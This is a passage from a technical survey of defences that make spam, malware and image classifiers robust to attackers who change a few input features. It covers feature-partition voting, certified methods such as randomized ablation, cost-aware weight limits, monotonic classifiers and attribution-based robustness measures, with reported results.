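The second term allows for chance in the selection of the test examples. With 5,248 test examples and δ = 0.01, it is about 2.1 percentage points. This bound uses fresh test data, so it doesn't depend on the number of features, whereas Dekel and colleagues' risk bound becomes useless when there are more features than training examples.

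In one experiment, 25 voters classified Arial letters as italic or not, and were wrong on about 6% of unaltered test examples. Mesterharm and colleagues calculated that the error rate would be at most 10% if an attacker changed any five features of each letter. The calculation assumes that every corrupted voter votes in the most damaging way, which a real attacker may not be able to arrange.

The bound covers only test-time changes to inputs that otherwise resemble the test data, so it doesn't account for new kinds of malware.

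### Fixed splits and overlapping subsets

With disjoint groups, having more voters means giving each of them fewer features. If n features form groups of size k, there are n/k voters, and changing l features corrupts at most a fraction lk/n of them. Mesterharm and colleagues call this a fixed split. They compared it with three methods that let the voters share features. The table applies their formulas to 900 features and voters with 100 features each:

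| Method | Number of voters | Share corrupted by four changes | Changes that leave most voters intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed split | 9 | at most 44% | 4 |
| Every possible subset of 100 | more than 10¹³⁰ | 38% | 5 |
| Random subspace | as many as the designer draws | about 38% on average, more if the attacker knows the subsets | depends on the draw |
| Shifted subsets | usually 900 | at most 44% | 4 |

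Using a classifier for every possible feature subset of a given size is impractical, but no method could do better with voters that each see that many features. Overlap between subsets helps a little because later feature changes often affect voters that earlier changes have already corrupted.

The random subspace method samples these subsets. By chance, some features appear in more of the sampled subsets than others, and an attacker who knows the subsets can target those features. The designer can compute the worst case for a particular sample, but Mesterharm and colleagues recommend the other methods against a strong attacker.

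Shifted subsets avoid drawing some features more often than others. With ten features numbered 0 to 9 and voters of size three, the designer might start with features 0, 4 and 8, then repeatedly move every number up by one, with 9 wrapping around to 0, to get 1, 5 and 9, then 2, 6 and 0. Ten voters use each feature exactly three times. The guarantee is the same as for a fixed split, but the designer gets many more voters without making them smaller. Mesterharm and colleagues had not yet finished evaluating this method, so they left it out of their experiments.

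### Why tolerance grows with features divided by group size

Mesterharm and colleagues proved that no choice of overlapping subsets can tolerate far more changes. Suppose h voters each use at least k of the n features. Their feature counts add up to at least hk, so at least hk/n voters must share some feature. An attacker who changes that feature corrupts at least a fraction k/n of the voters.

The remaining voters don't use the changed feature, so each of them draws its k features from the other n − 1. By the same reasoning, one of those features must be used by at least a fraction k/(n − 1) of the remaining voters, and the attacker changes that one next. After l changes, the share of voters still intact is at most

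(1 − k/n) · (1 − k/(n − 1)) · … · (1 − k/(n − l + 1))

Using every possible subset leaves exactly this share intact, so no choice of subsets can do better. When n is much larger than k, the share falls to one half after about 0.69 · n/k changes. A fixed split reaches that point after 0.5 · n/k changes. Either way, tolerating twice as many changes means roughly halving the number of features per voter.

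### Measured results on eight datasets

Mesterharm and colleagues compared an ordinary random forest with two voting ensembles, one that divided the features among its voters in a fixed split and one that gave each voter one of 500 random subsets. Each voter was itself a random forest. The simulated attacker changed up to 35 features per input. It favoured informative features and moved each one it changed to the extreme value on the other side of that feature's average, but it didn't search for the most damaging combination.

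| Task | Features | Result compared with an ordinary forest |
|---|---|---|
| Arduino board: what it is running, from its radio emissions | 1,024 | much better; the ordinary forest was eventually wrong almost half the time |
| Raspberry Pi: the same | 1,024 | slightly worse at first, clearly better beyond 10 changes |
| Smart meter: the same | 512 | much better; voting was hardly affected |
| Italic letters | 409 | much better, with errors rising slowly up to 35 changes |
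| Botnet attack in network traffic | 115 | tolerated about twice as many changes, then declined quickly after 20 |
| Floor of a building, from Wi-Fi signals | 520 | little effect on any method |
| Marital status, from census data | 68 | less accurate on unaltered data, better once changes began |
| Type of forest cover | 54 | better with one or two changes |

On the forest cover data, every method did worse than always predicting the most common class when there were more than two changes. On the census data, accuracy on unaltered data dropped quickly with more than three voters, so the vote was limited to three, which can tolerate at most one corrupted voter.

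These results are much better than the guarantees. On the Arduino data, each voter saw about one-thirteenth of the features. A fixed split with 13 voters can certify a decision against at most six changed features, and only when the vote is unanimous. Good results beyond six changes depend on the attacker not choosing the most damaging ones. That assumption may be fair for radio interference, the problem that led Mesterharm and colleagues to develop the methods, but not for a malware author who knows the classifier. They also reported the best of nine group counts for the fixed split, which makes it look somewhat better than it would in use.

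### Later certified methods

An attacker who can influence the training data might be able to corrupt a classifier before anyone uses it. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ₀ Adversarial Attacks* (2023) introduced feature partition aggregation, which extends the voting guarantee to this case. If an attacker controls one feature in every training example and every later input, the voters that don't use that feature end up the same after training and cast the same votes, so the counting argument still holds. The guarantee doesn't cover false labels, because all voters learn from the same labels.

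This protection suits data collected from several sources, where a single compromised supplier could falsify a few features of every record. The guarantees cover changes to inputs, training data or both. According to the paper, they were larger than those of randomized ablation, previously the leading certified defence against sparse attacks at test time.

Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Partitioning for Robust Tree Ensembles and their Certification in Adversarial Scenarios*, partition the features so that an attacker can't affect a majority of the models. If the attacker changes at most b features, 2b + 1 disjoint groups are enough, since at least b + 1 models remain intact. The prediction can still be wrong, because if all b corrupted models vote for the wrong class, one error among the b + 1 intact models decides the vote in the attacker's favour.

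Calzavara and colleagues therefore added a way to approximate the lowest accuracy that an attacker could force on a given dataset. It analyzes the trees directly, which is faster than computing the best attack on each input. In tests on public datasets, the partitioned forests resisted evasion better than tree models trained with existing adversarial methods.

Randomized ablation can use a single classifier for every group of pixels. In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, Levine and Feizi (2019) remove a random selection of an image's pixels, classify what is left, and repeat this many times with other selections. They predict the class that is chosen most often. Each repetition counts as one vote based on a random subset of pixels, so the formula for every possible subset gives the share of votes that an attacker can affect. For instance, if each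 vote uses 50 of 784 pixels, an attacker who changes eight pixels affects about 41% of the votes. The winning class then needs a lead of more than 82 percentage points to guarantee that the prediction won't change.

For half of the handwritten digits in their test, Levine and Feizi could certify that no change to eight or fewer pixels would alter the prediction. For large photographs, the median was 16 pixels. A method that added random noise instead of removing pixels had medians of four for digits and one for photographs. Attacks on the digits had to change a median of 31 pixels to succeed, compared with 22 for the best earlier defence, and Levine and Feizi's method reduced accuracy by about 2.3%. The gap between 8 and 31 could mean that the certificate understates the classifier's robustness, that better attacks would need fewer pixels, or both. The method's main drawback is the extra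 computation at prediction time, since the classifier has to run many times on every image. Because the method samples the votes, the certificate also has a small chance of being wrong, which more samples reduce.

### Patches on images

A certificate that covers changes to 16 pixels is of little use against a printed sticker, because a 32-by-32-pixel patch changes 1,024 pixels. But those pixels are all next to each other, so a designer can limit how many votes the patch affects by letting each vote depend on only a small region of the image.

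Suppose an image is 224 pixels wide and each vote uses a vertical band of 20 columns. There is one vote for each of the 224 starting columns, and bands that reach the right edge continue on the left. A patch 32 columns wide then overlaps 32 + 20 − 1 = 51 bands, whatever its height. The prediction can't change if the winner leads by more than 2 × 51 = 102 votes. If the same 32 columns were scattered evenly across the image, they would overlap every band, so the certificate holds only for changes confined to one patch.

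Some classifiers add up scores for different regions instead of counting votes. They need a cap on each region's score, or a single patch could outweigh the rest of the image. When each vote is based on one band of the image, a patch affects fewer votes if the bands are narrower, but it is also harder to recognise anything from each band.

### Picking the voters at random

Some designers also prevent the attacker from knowing which classifiers will vote. Yang and Chen train a pool of trees and use a random selection for each prediction. In their example with three trees, an attacker can evade one particular tree by changing one feature, and a majority of the three by changing two. If the filter uses only two of the trees and lets an email through only when both accept it, evasion can take three changes. But the increase to three comes from requiring both trees to agree, which would presumably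 also flag more legitimate email.

The method of Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues, called RESSAP, also chooses voters at random. It ranks the features by their importance to an existing classifier, by how little small random noise in each one affects its accuracy, and by the sum of the two. Each voter receives the top features from one of these rankings, and training adds noise to the data. In the main test, about a third of the ten voters took part in each prediction. The attacker could submit inputs and see the resulting labels:

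| Version | Accuracy on unaltered data | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Single SVM | 94.2% | 100% |
| RESSAP without feature selection | 91.7% | 51.5% |
| RESSAP without added noise | 97.2% | 36.8% |
| RESSAP without random choice of voters | 96.5% | 35.6% |
| RESSAP | 96.5% | 32.5% |

In 78% of cases, the attacker also needed more queries against RESSAP than against the SVM. Choosing voters at random lowered the attacker's success rate by only about three percentage points, so most of the improvement came from the other parts of the method.

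The test gives little evidence about sparse attacks on real data, because it used 600 artificial examples with ten features and a dense attack that minimised the L2 norm of the change. RESSAP also has no certificate. Half of its classifiers take their features from the top of the same combined ranking, so at least half of the ensemble uses the highest-ranked feature. Random choice is also a weak defence against a spammer, because someone who sends thousands of copies of an email needs only some of them to get through.

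### How small should the groups be?

More groups tolerate more changes, but only if each group still contains enough information to classify inputs. The balance depends on how many features are informative. Suppose that 27 features each average +0.58 in malicious inputs and −0.58 in benign ones, with a standard deviation of 1, and that all other features are useless. The features are independent, the designer spreads the 27 useful ones as evenly as possible over the groups, and each voter learns to ignore the rest. The table shows the share of inputs that would be classified correctly whatever the attacker did to the stated number of features, with no limit on their values:

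| Voters | Accuracy of one voter | No changes | 1 change | 2 changes | 4 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 96% | 99% | 88% | 0% | 0% |
| 9 | 84% | 99% | 96% | 84% | 21% |
| 27 | 72% | 99% | 98% | 95% | 79% |
| 81 | 72% for 27 voters, 50% for 54 | 91% | 87% | 81% | 67% |

With up to 27 voters, using smaller feature groups barely reduces accuracy on unaltered inputs, because the vote makes up for individual errors. Beyond that, the added voters have no useful information and only add noise. Mesterharm and colleagues found a similar optimum in practice and suggest locating it with separate validation data. Designers can do this without knowing how many features an attacker will change, although the best group size depends somewhat on how many changed features they prepare for.

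Real voters do worse than this calculation suggests because their errors aren't independent. An unusual legitimate email may look like spam to most voters, and adding voters doesn't correct an error they share.

Some tasks can't be divided among voters. Suppose an app is malicious only if it has three particular features together, and no other feature helps predict them. A voter can recognise such an app only if it sees all three. Mesterharm and colleagues calculated that with 1,000 features, each voter would need more than 793 of them for an even chance of seeing all three. With groups that large, changing a single feature corrupts most of the voters. But no other method would do better, since removing any one of the three features makes the app look benign to every classifier.

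Voting therefore needs redundant features that an attacker has to change separately. In Android malware, the features are often redundant but can be changed together. If the traces of a text-messaging function are in different groups, for example, removing that function can corrupt several voters at once. Mesterharm and colleagues recommend putting features that depend on each other in the same group. This makes the count of corrupted voters reliable again, but it leaves all the other voters without the evidence of text messaging.

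Drebin's data poses a further difficulty because any given app lacks most of the features. With many small groups, few or none of a typical voter's features would be present in the app, so its vote would depend largely on their absence. An attacker could then add one benign feature to each of several such groups. The certificate would still hold, but the leads would probably be too small to certify many changes.

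## Setting limits by how easily each feature can be changed

Weight caps and voting both count how many features an attacker changes, as if every change took the same effort. But a spammer can reword a sentence in seconds, while moving to a new web server costs money. The effort also depends on the direction of the change. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, point out that removing Microsoft's digital signature from a program is easier than adding one to malware. Several methods use these differences in effort to decide how much each feature may influence a classification.

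### An even filter that is cheap to evade

Suppose a spam filter has eleven yes/no features: ten suspicious words and a link to a known spam server. Replacing a word takes the spammer 1 unit of effort, and moving to a new server takes 50. Each of the three filters below has a bias of −5 and weights that sum to 11, so an email with all eleven features scores 6.

| Filter | Weight of the server | Weight of each word | Evenness E₂ | Fewest changes to evade | Lowest cost to evade |
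|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Mixed | 3 | 0.8 | 0.33 | 5 | 8 |
| Server-heavy | 6 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 2 | 51 |

Evading the even filter takes the most changes but costs the least, because the spammer can replace seven words and keep the server. On the server-heavy filter, replacing all ten words only lowers the score to 1, so the spammer has to pay for a new server. If replacing words were free, evading the even filter would be too, but evading the server-heavy filter would still cost 50.

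A feature that is hard to change protects only against inputs that have it, though. Spam from an unrecognized server scores 5 on the even filter and 0 on the server-heavy one, so a spammer has to replace six words to evade the first but only one to evade the second.

The minimum number of changes has a counterpart for costs. If changing feature j costs a_j, each unit the attacker spends lowers the score by at most the largest ratio |w_j|/a_j. Therefore

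total cost > f(x) / max(|w_j| / a_j)

To keep this minimum high, a designer should limit each weight in proportion to how hard its feature is to change. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, 2023) derives a general form of this rule for cases where people adjust their data to get a loan, a job or a university place.

### Different limits for different features

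Sec-SVM allows different limits for different features, though Demontis and colleagues didn't test this. According to them, attackers can rename some app components and hide network addresses, so a designer could set tighter upper limits for these features than for permissions. They also point out that a detector can make additions harder by ignoring code that the app never runs. Attackers would then have to add features to code that does run, which is more likely to break the app.

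*Robust Machine Learning for Malware Detection over Time* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) introduces SVM-CB, which chooses the weights to limit based on how features have changed over time instead of estimates of how hard they are to change. It first trains an ordinary SVM and multiplies each feature's weight by how fast the feature's frequency in malware is changing. For example, if a feature with a weight of −1 spreads to another 2% of malware each month, it lowers malware's average score by 0.02 a month. SVM-CB then retrains the SVM, capping the size of the weights only for the features that lower the score fastest.

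An ordinary SVM and SVM-CB were trained on Android apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years. The ordinary SVM's average score for malware fell below zero after ten months. By the study's measure, about 100 of the 465,608 features caused most of the decline. Some were common web addresses that counted as evidence that an app was benign but were becoming more frequent in malware. SVM-CB's performance declined more slowly.

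A designer may therefore need to restrict only a few features. But past trends also reflect ordinary changes in software, and a feature can look stable simply because no attacker has yet had a reason to change it.

### Choosing features with the attacker in mind

Zhang and colleagues consider attackers before training the final classifier, when choosing its features. They score each candidate set of features by

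accuracy on unaltered inputs + λ · average minimum change needed to evade

where λ sets how much security counts. One version starts with no features and repeatedly adds whichever raises this total most. The other starts with all features and removes them one at a time.

Every candidate set requires training classifiers and simulating attacks on them. To choose 100 words out of 500, the first version scores 45,050 sets. Zhang and colleagues consider this much computation acceptable because designers often select features before the filter goes into use.

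In tests on spam that counted every changed word equally, the first version with 100 to 400 words was about as accurate on unaltered email as ordinary feature selection, and it always detected significantly more of the altered spam. But even attackers who had only a substitute classifier trained on 500 emails could evade the filter almost every time by changing up to 20 words, if they knew which words it used.

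In a test on PDF files, the simulated attackers could add keywords but not remove them. The method mostly kept keywords that were more common in malicious files, so attackers had fewer benign keywords to imitate. It usually did better than ordinary feature selection, but results varied widely between runs, and few of the differences under white-box attack were statistically significant.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the evenness of the weights could replace the simulated attacks. Across 200 linear classifiers, evenness had almost no correlation with the number of changes needed to evade the classifier. They suggest this is because evenness ignores which features the inputs contain. The 200 classifiers may also have been too similar in evenness to show an effect.

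### Replacing one feature with another

Discarding features that are easy to change loses evidence, as the manifest-only version of Sec-SVM showed, and can make evasion easier. Li and Vorobeychik (2014), in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, studied attackers who replace a feature with an equivalent one that the classifier doesn't use. If a spammer writes "complimentary" instead of "free", the toy filter's score falls by 0.8 even though the offer is the same.

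Earlier models of evasion penalized the attacker for every changed word, but Li and Vorobeychik's model applies no penalty when the attacker replaces a word with an equivalent one. In simulated attacks on a spam filter trained on emails from the company Enron, this greatly reduced the penalty for evasion, and larger groups of equivalent words reduced it further.

They then trained four kinds of classifier on the Enron emails, using between 5 and 1,000 features. The error rate typically stopped improving beyond a certain number of features when there was no attack, but the best number was usually higher under attack. A designer who removes words that seem redundant may therefore remove the ones spammers would switch to.

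Their simpler remedy is to give each group of equivalent features a single shared feature, which equals 1 if any member of the group occurs. Replacing one member with another then has no effect on the score. On the Enron data, this often did much better under attack than two earlier methods designed for adversarial settings. It did relatively poorly on Ling-spam, another email collection, where an ordinary SVM already had a fairly low error rate. Grouping can also discard useful distinctions. For example, a rule that treats words as equivalent if they differ by up to two letters would group "cash" with "case".

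Their other remedy trains a linear classifier against simulated attackers:

1. Group the malicious training examples into about 100 clusters and treat the average of each cluster as one attacker's preferred message.
2. Train a classifier against the attacks found so far, with an L1 penalty that discourages unnecessary features.
3. Let each attacker look for a cheap way to evade this classifier, within a budget for changes and a limited number of test messages.
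4. Add the new attacks to the list and retrain until the attackers find no more.

This method had lower error rates than all the alternatives on the two email collections and a set of internet advertisements. When the attackers could send more test messages, training gave weight to more features, despite the L1 penalty.

### Decision trees that take costs into account

Decision trees have no weights to limit, so Chen and colleagues use costs to choose the thresholds at which the trees branch. An expert rates the cost to an attacker of raising and of lowering each feature as negligible, low, medium or high. Each rating sets how far the attacker can move the feature. In one setting, with features scaled from 0 to 1, these limits are 0.12, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.

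For each threshold it considers, the training algorithm identifies the nearby training examples that an attacker could move across it. It takes these examples one by one and puts each on the side that makes the split worse. It then picks the threshold that best separates the classes after these placements.

In an example with six training points, the ordinary threshold classifies all six correctly, but an attacker can push two of them across it, which cuts accuracy to 67%. Another threshold misclassifies one point, but the attacker can't push any points across it, so accuracy stays at 83%.

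Chen and colleagues tested the method on harmful links posted on Twitter, using 25 features. Spammers can easily add redirects to a link, but they can hardly control how far apart their servers are. The simulated white-box attacker looked for the cheapest successful set of changes. The table gives the average cost under two price lists, where moving a feature across its full range in a direction rated negligible costs 1:

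| Training method | Accuracy | False positives | Evasion cost, changes rated high impossible | Evasion cost, changes rated high possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.4% | 0.9% | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| Equal ranges of 0.03 | 96.6% | 5.5% | 0.080 | 0.070 |
| Equal ranges of 0.10 | 91.9% | 12.0% | 0.156 | 0.133 |
| Cost-based, no range for high-cost changes | 96.5% | 4.1% | 0.106 | 0.078 |
| Cost-based, small range for high-cost changes | 97.8% | 2.7% | 0.104 | 0.090 |

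The best cost-based model had an evasion cost 10.6 times that of the ordinary one. That cost was still low, at 0.106, which is only enough to move one negligible-cost feature by about a tenth of its range. Equal ranges of 0.10 raised the evasion cost further, but the resulting model flagged 12% of benign links. The cost ratings therefore helped mainly by reducing false alarms for a given level of protection.

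Part of that benefit may have come from a better training algorithm, because the models with equal ranges used an older one. When Chen and colleagues compared the two algorithms with equal ranges on other data, theirs increased the change needed for evasion by a factor of 1.25 on average. Wider ranges also didn't always help. In the family that included the best cost-based model, the model with the widest ranges had an evasion cost of only 0.034.

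In the weighted random forest of Yang and Chen, the factor that multiplies each feature's usefulness also depends on cost:

e^(−r · d / c)

where d is the feature's differential ratio, c is the cost of changing it, and r sets the strength of the adjustment. With r = 1.5, a feature with a ratio of 0.53 gets a factor of 0.45 if its cost is 1 and 0.67 if its cost is 2.

On the spam data, attackers who could change four features succeeded 64% of the time against an ordinary random forest and 35% of the time against the weighted forest with randomly chosen trees. On the network intrusion data, with three changes allowed, their success rate fell from 95% to 55%. But Yang and Chen treated every feature as equally hard to change, so these gains came from discouraging the use of vulnerable features and from choosing trees at random. The experiments didn't test limits that vary with how hard each feature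 is to change.

*Adversarial robustness with nonuniform perturbations* uses unequal ranges in adversarial training. It sets them based on how features correlate in the data and how important they are, so an expert doesn't have to rate each feature. In tests on malware, credit risk and spam, this protected better against realistic attacks than equal ranges did.

### Classifiers that ignore added benign features

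Attackers can usually add features more easily than they can remove them, so *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides and colleagues, 2018) trains classifiers whose score never falls when a feature's value rises. That is, if xⱼ ≤ x′ⱼ for every feature j, then f(x) ≤ f(x′). A linear classifier has this property, called monotonicity, if none of its weights is negative. The toy filter would have to give "meeting" and "invoice" a weight of zero or more, so a spammer could no longer use them to cancel out "winner" and "free".

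The protection holds for any number of additions, but only if attackers can't lower the features. Incer and colleagues went through 13 categories of features of Windows programs and treated them according to what an attacker could easily change:

- They kept features that attackers can easily add but not remove, such as imported system functions.
- They reversed features that attackers can easily remove but not add. The feature for a trusted company's signature, for instance, equals 1 when the signature is missing.
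- They dropped features that attackers can change either way, such as network addresses.

They also merged interchangeable features, replacing the names of individual packers (tools for hiding a program's contents) with one feature for the use of any packer. Switching packers then doesn't change that feature, much as with Li and Vorobeychik's shared features.

About 100,000 of the original 200,000 features remained. Incer and colleagues trained on older scans of programs and tested on newer ones, at five different dates. On average, the monotonic classifier, which used decision trees, caught 61.9% of malware with 1.0% false positives. An ordinary classifier with all the features caught 74.6% with 0.9% false positives. The gap includes the losses from both dropping features and requiring monotonicity.

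Flagging a program when either classifier flags it recovers most of the loss. One such combination caught 73% of malware with a false positive rate of about 1%. Its monotonic classifier alone caught 56%, and attackers can't hide those programs by adding features, though they might be able to hide the other 17%.

Microsoft added monotonic classifiers to its Defender antivirus service in late 2018 and runs them alongside ordinary ones. The monotonic classifiers catch less malware overall, but on an average of 200,000 devices a month, one of them blocks malware that the other classifiers miss. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies the same idea to neural networks that monitor a running program. Further activity can't make the program look less suspicious, so harmless actions can't offset earlier malicious ones.

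### When the cost estimates are wrong

All these methods depend on someone judging correctly what attackers can change, and that judgment can be wrong. Incer and colleagues assumed that malware authors couldn't obtain a trusted company's signature. They were cautious, counting only well-known signers with no record of signing malware. But Microsoft describes criminals who impersonated registered businesses and obtained trusted certificates for their malware. Microsoft's monotonic classifiers therefore ignore certificates.

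Estimating how hard each feature is to change is also a lot of work. An expert can rate 25 features in both directions, but not Drebin's million. Chen and colleagues suggest rating whole groups of similar features instead. Even accurate ratings for single features may be misleading when combined, because editing a real file to change one feature can also change others.

A small error in the estimated costs can greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld proved that for any two different sets of relative costs, however similar, there is a dataset on which a classifier that makes no errors under one set does no better than guessing under the other. This rules out a general guarantee that a close estimate will be good enough. However, they constructed the dataset as a worst case, so the proof doesn't show that small errors would do as much harm on ordinary data.

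Suppose the price of a new server in the spam example falls from 50 to 1. The server-heavy filter then costs 2 to evade, while the even filter still costs 7. A designer who knows nothing about costs therefore has good reason to set equal limits.

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld propose a method for designers who know the costs only roughly. It trains the classifier to minimise the loss under the worst costs in a plausible range. If a new server costs between 5 and 50, evasion costs at least 7 with the even filter, 8 with the mixed one and 6 with the server-heavy one, so the mixed filter is the safest. The range has to include the true cost, but they advise making it no wider than necessary. If it extended down to 1, the even filter would again be the safest.

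## Measuring how many features a nonlinear model depends on

A nonlinear model has no single weight per feature, because the effect of changing one feature depends on the others. Suppose a detector scores apps by

f(x) = 3x₁x₂ + x₁ − 2x₃ − 1

where x₁ is permission to send text messages, x₂ is permission to read contacts, and x₃ is a feature typical of benign apps. Removing x₂ lowers the score by 3 if the app can also send text messages, and by nothing if it can't.

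One way to measure how many features a nonlinear model depends on is to compute attributions for individual decisions and measure how evenly they are spread across the features. The other is to prove, for a given input, that no change to any k features alters the decision.

### Three attribution methods

The three methods below all use the gradient, which lists how steeply the score rises with each feature at a given input.

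- **Gradient** uses these slopes as they are.
- **Gradient\*Input** multiplies each slope by the feature's value, so features that the app lacks get zero.
- **Integrated Gradients** moves in a straight line from a baseline, usually an input of all zeros, to the actual input. It averages each slope along the way and multiplies the average by the feature's total change.

An app with both permissions and without the benign feature scores 3. Its attributions are:

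| Method | Send texts (present) | Read contacts (present) | Benign feature (absent) | Evenness E₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 3 | −2 | 0.75 |
| Gradient\*Input | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0.58 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.53 |

The slope for sending texts rises from 1 at the baseline to 4 at the app, and its average between the two is 2.5. The Integrated Gradients values add up to 4, which is the difference between this app's score and the score of −1 for an app with no features. The Gradient\*Input values add up to 7 because they count the joint effect of the two permissions twice.

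For a linear classifier, Gradient returns the weights, which are the same for every input. If the baseline is all zeros, the other two methods return the weights of the features that are present.

Attributions are much faster to compute than attacks. According to Melis and colleagues, a full security test of a nonlinear classifier can take hundreds of thousands of steps, whereas Gradient and Gradient\*Input require one gradient per app and Integrated Gradients usually requires only a few. If evenly spread attributions reliably indicated robustness, designers could compare the robustness of models without attacking them.

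### Testing whether even attributions go with robustness

Melis and colleagues tested this idea on Drebin's features with five classifiers. Four were linear: the standard SVM, Sec-SVM, logistic regression and ridge regression, which fits the labels by squared error. The fifth was a nonlinear SVM with the RBF kernel. They used the Drebin collection and Tesseract, a newer collection of 116,993 benign and 12,735 malicious apps from 2014 to 2016. Tesseract's malware is harder to recognise. Typically only 4 to 10 virus scanners flagged each app, compared with 30 to 35 for Drebin's malware.

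In each of five runs, the classifiers were trained on 60,000 apps, and a white-box attacker then altered 1,000 malicious apps from the rest. The attacker could add features but not remove any. Sec-SVM, usually with all weights between −0.25 and 0.25, caught slightly less unaltered malware than the other classifiers, but evading it took more than 20 added features on average.

To express robustness as one number per app, they took e^(−loss) after the attack and averaged it over attacks of different sizes. The result is close to 1 if the app still scores well above the threshold and approaches 0 as the attack pushes it further to the benign side. They then correlated this number with the evenness of the app's attributions. The table gives the Pearson correlations for Gradient\*Input, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 none:

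| Classifier | Drebin, E₁ | Drebin, E₂ | Tesseract, E₁ | Tesseract, E₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear SVM | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Sec-SVM | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Logistic regression | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| SVM | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Ridge regression | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

Integrated Gradients necessarily gave identical results for the linear classifiers, and gave similar or better ones for the nonlinear SVM on Drebin. Plain Gradient was unreliable. For the nonlinear SVM, the correlation between gradient evenness (E₁) and robustness was 0.04 on Drebin and −0.78 on Tesseract, where more even gradients went with less robustness. For the linear classifiers, the correlation is undefined because every app has the same gradient.

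The statistical support is weaker than the text of the paper suggests. Melis and colleagues write that on Tesseract, every result for the two better methods had a p-value below 0.01, but their results table lists most of the p-values for ridge regression only as below 0.1. The p-values also mostly fit a sample of about 100 apps, although the paper mentions 1,000. With 100 apps, a measured correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true correlation from about zero to 0.36.

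### Why the correlation is hard to interpret

These correlations compare apps within one classifier, so they indicate which apps are harder to disguise from, say, Sec-SVM. Melis and colleagues also compared classifiers, which is more relevant to a designer, who wants to know which one is harder to evade. They again found a significant connection, this time between a classifier's average evenness and its average detection rate under attacks of 1 to 50 changes. But this comparison covers only five learning methods, and one of them, Sec-SVM, was built to have even weights.

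Two of their example apps show the difference. The last column is the smallest number of added features that evaded the classifier:

| App | Classifier | E₁ | E₂ | Additions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FakeInstaller | Nonlinear SVM | 0.46 | 0.22 | 6 |
| FakeInstaller | Sec-SVM | 0.73 | 0.66 | 31 |
| Plankton | Nonlinear SVM | 0.61 | 0.26 | 31 |
| Plankton | Sec-SVM | 0.63 | 0.53 | 39 |

For each app, the classifier with more even attributions took more additions to evade. But Sec-SVM was harder to evade on the app where its attributions were less even. The nonlinear SVM, with an E₂ of 0.26 on one app, took as many additions to evade as Sec-SVM did with an E₂ of 0.66 on the other.

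A more basic problem is that Gradient\*Input and Integrated Gradients give zero to absent features, which are the only ones this attacker can use. Suppose an email contains five suspicious words, each with a weight of 1, and two filters both have a bias of −3. Both filters give the email a score of 2 and identical attributions, spread evenly over the five words. But the spammer has to add five benign words to evade the first filter, whose benign words all have weights of −0.5, and only one to evade the second, whose single benign word has a weight of −3.

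In a linear classifier, the attacker adds the absent features with the most negative weights. These are nearly the same for every app, so differences in robustness between apps must come mostly from their starting scores. Apps with more even attributions probably tend to have higher scores, perhaps because they contain more suspicious features, which would explain why evenness correlated with robustness. For the four linear classifiers, attributions aren't much help, because a designer could read the score directly and sort the weights to find exactly how many additions an attacker needs. Attributions would be useful mainly for nonlinear models, and the study included only one.

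The number of features in an app may also have affected the measure. Melis and colleagues write that they counted 1,000 features per app, but the E₂ values in the table above only fit counts of about 43 for FakeInstaller and 204 for Plankton, presumably the numbers of features actually present. If the correlations did use 1,000, an app with 200 equally important features would have an E₂ of 0.2 and one with 40 would have 0.04, so evenness would largely measure how many features an app has.

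The paper is also unclear about whether the attributions were computed before or after the attack. Its description of the method refers to manipulated malware, but its description of the experiment refers to malware from the test set. The two example apps seem to be unaltered, since the feature count is the same for both classifiers, which would be unlikely after attacks that added 6 features in one case and 31 in the other. If the attributions for the correlations came from altered apps, the added features would have been present, but the evenness would partly describe the attack. Computing the evenness would also require running the attack, which the method was meant to avoid.

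### Adversarial training can concentrate attributions

Melis and colleagues suggest a training penalty for uneven attributions, but leave it for future work. Adversarial training against dense attacks has the opposite effect. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, analysed a single training step for models with one layer of weights, where the attacker may shift every feature by up to ε. Let a be a feature's average in malicious inputs, and −a its average in benign ones. If the feature is independent of the others within each class and has a positive weight, the average change in that weight is at most

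g · (a − ε)

where g, which is never negative, is the average slope of the loss. The step therefore tends to shrink the weights of features whose averages are below ε, the same features that the best linear classifier against such attacks ignores.

Chalasani and colleagues then measured attributions with the Gini index, which is 0 when all are equal and approaches 1 when one feature has everything. With many features, it is almost exactly 1 − E₁. The table shows how much the index rose for Integrated Gradients compared with ordinary training:

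| Dataset | Model | Rise after adversarial training | Rise with an L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | neural network | 0.06 | 0.004 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | neural network | 0.06 | 0.008 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | neural network | 0.081 | 0.022 |
| Mushrooms | logistic regression | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Spam | logistic regression | 0.17 | 0.15 |

Adversarial training reduced accuracy by 0.6% to 4.7%. An L1 penalty on the weights concentrated attributions about as much as adversarial training did in logistic regression, but much less in the networks. Evidently, a network can have sparse weights and still rely on many inputs.

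Chalasani and colleagues saw this concentration as an advantage, because an explanation with few features is easier to read. Duan, Chen and colleagues (2023) treat it as a weakness in *Inequality Phenomenon in l∞-Adversarial Training, and Its Unrealized Threats*. They found that a few features dominated the predictions of adversarially trained networks, and that this dominance increased with the strength of the attacks used in training. Covering those features or replacing them with noise easily caused errors, and the networks were less robust to such changes than ordinarily trained ones.

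### Training networks to have even attributions

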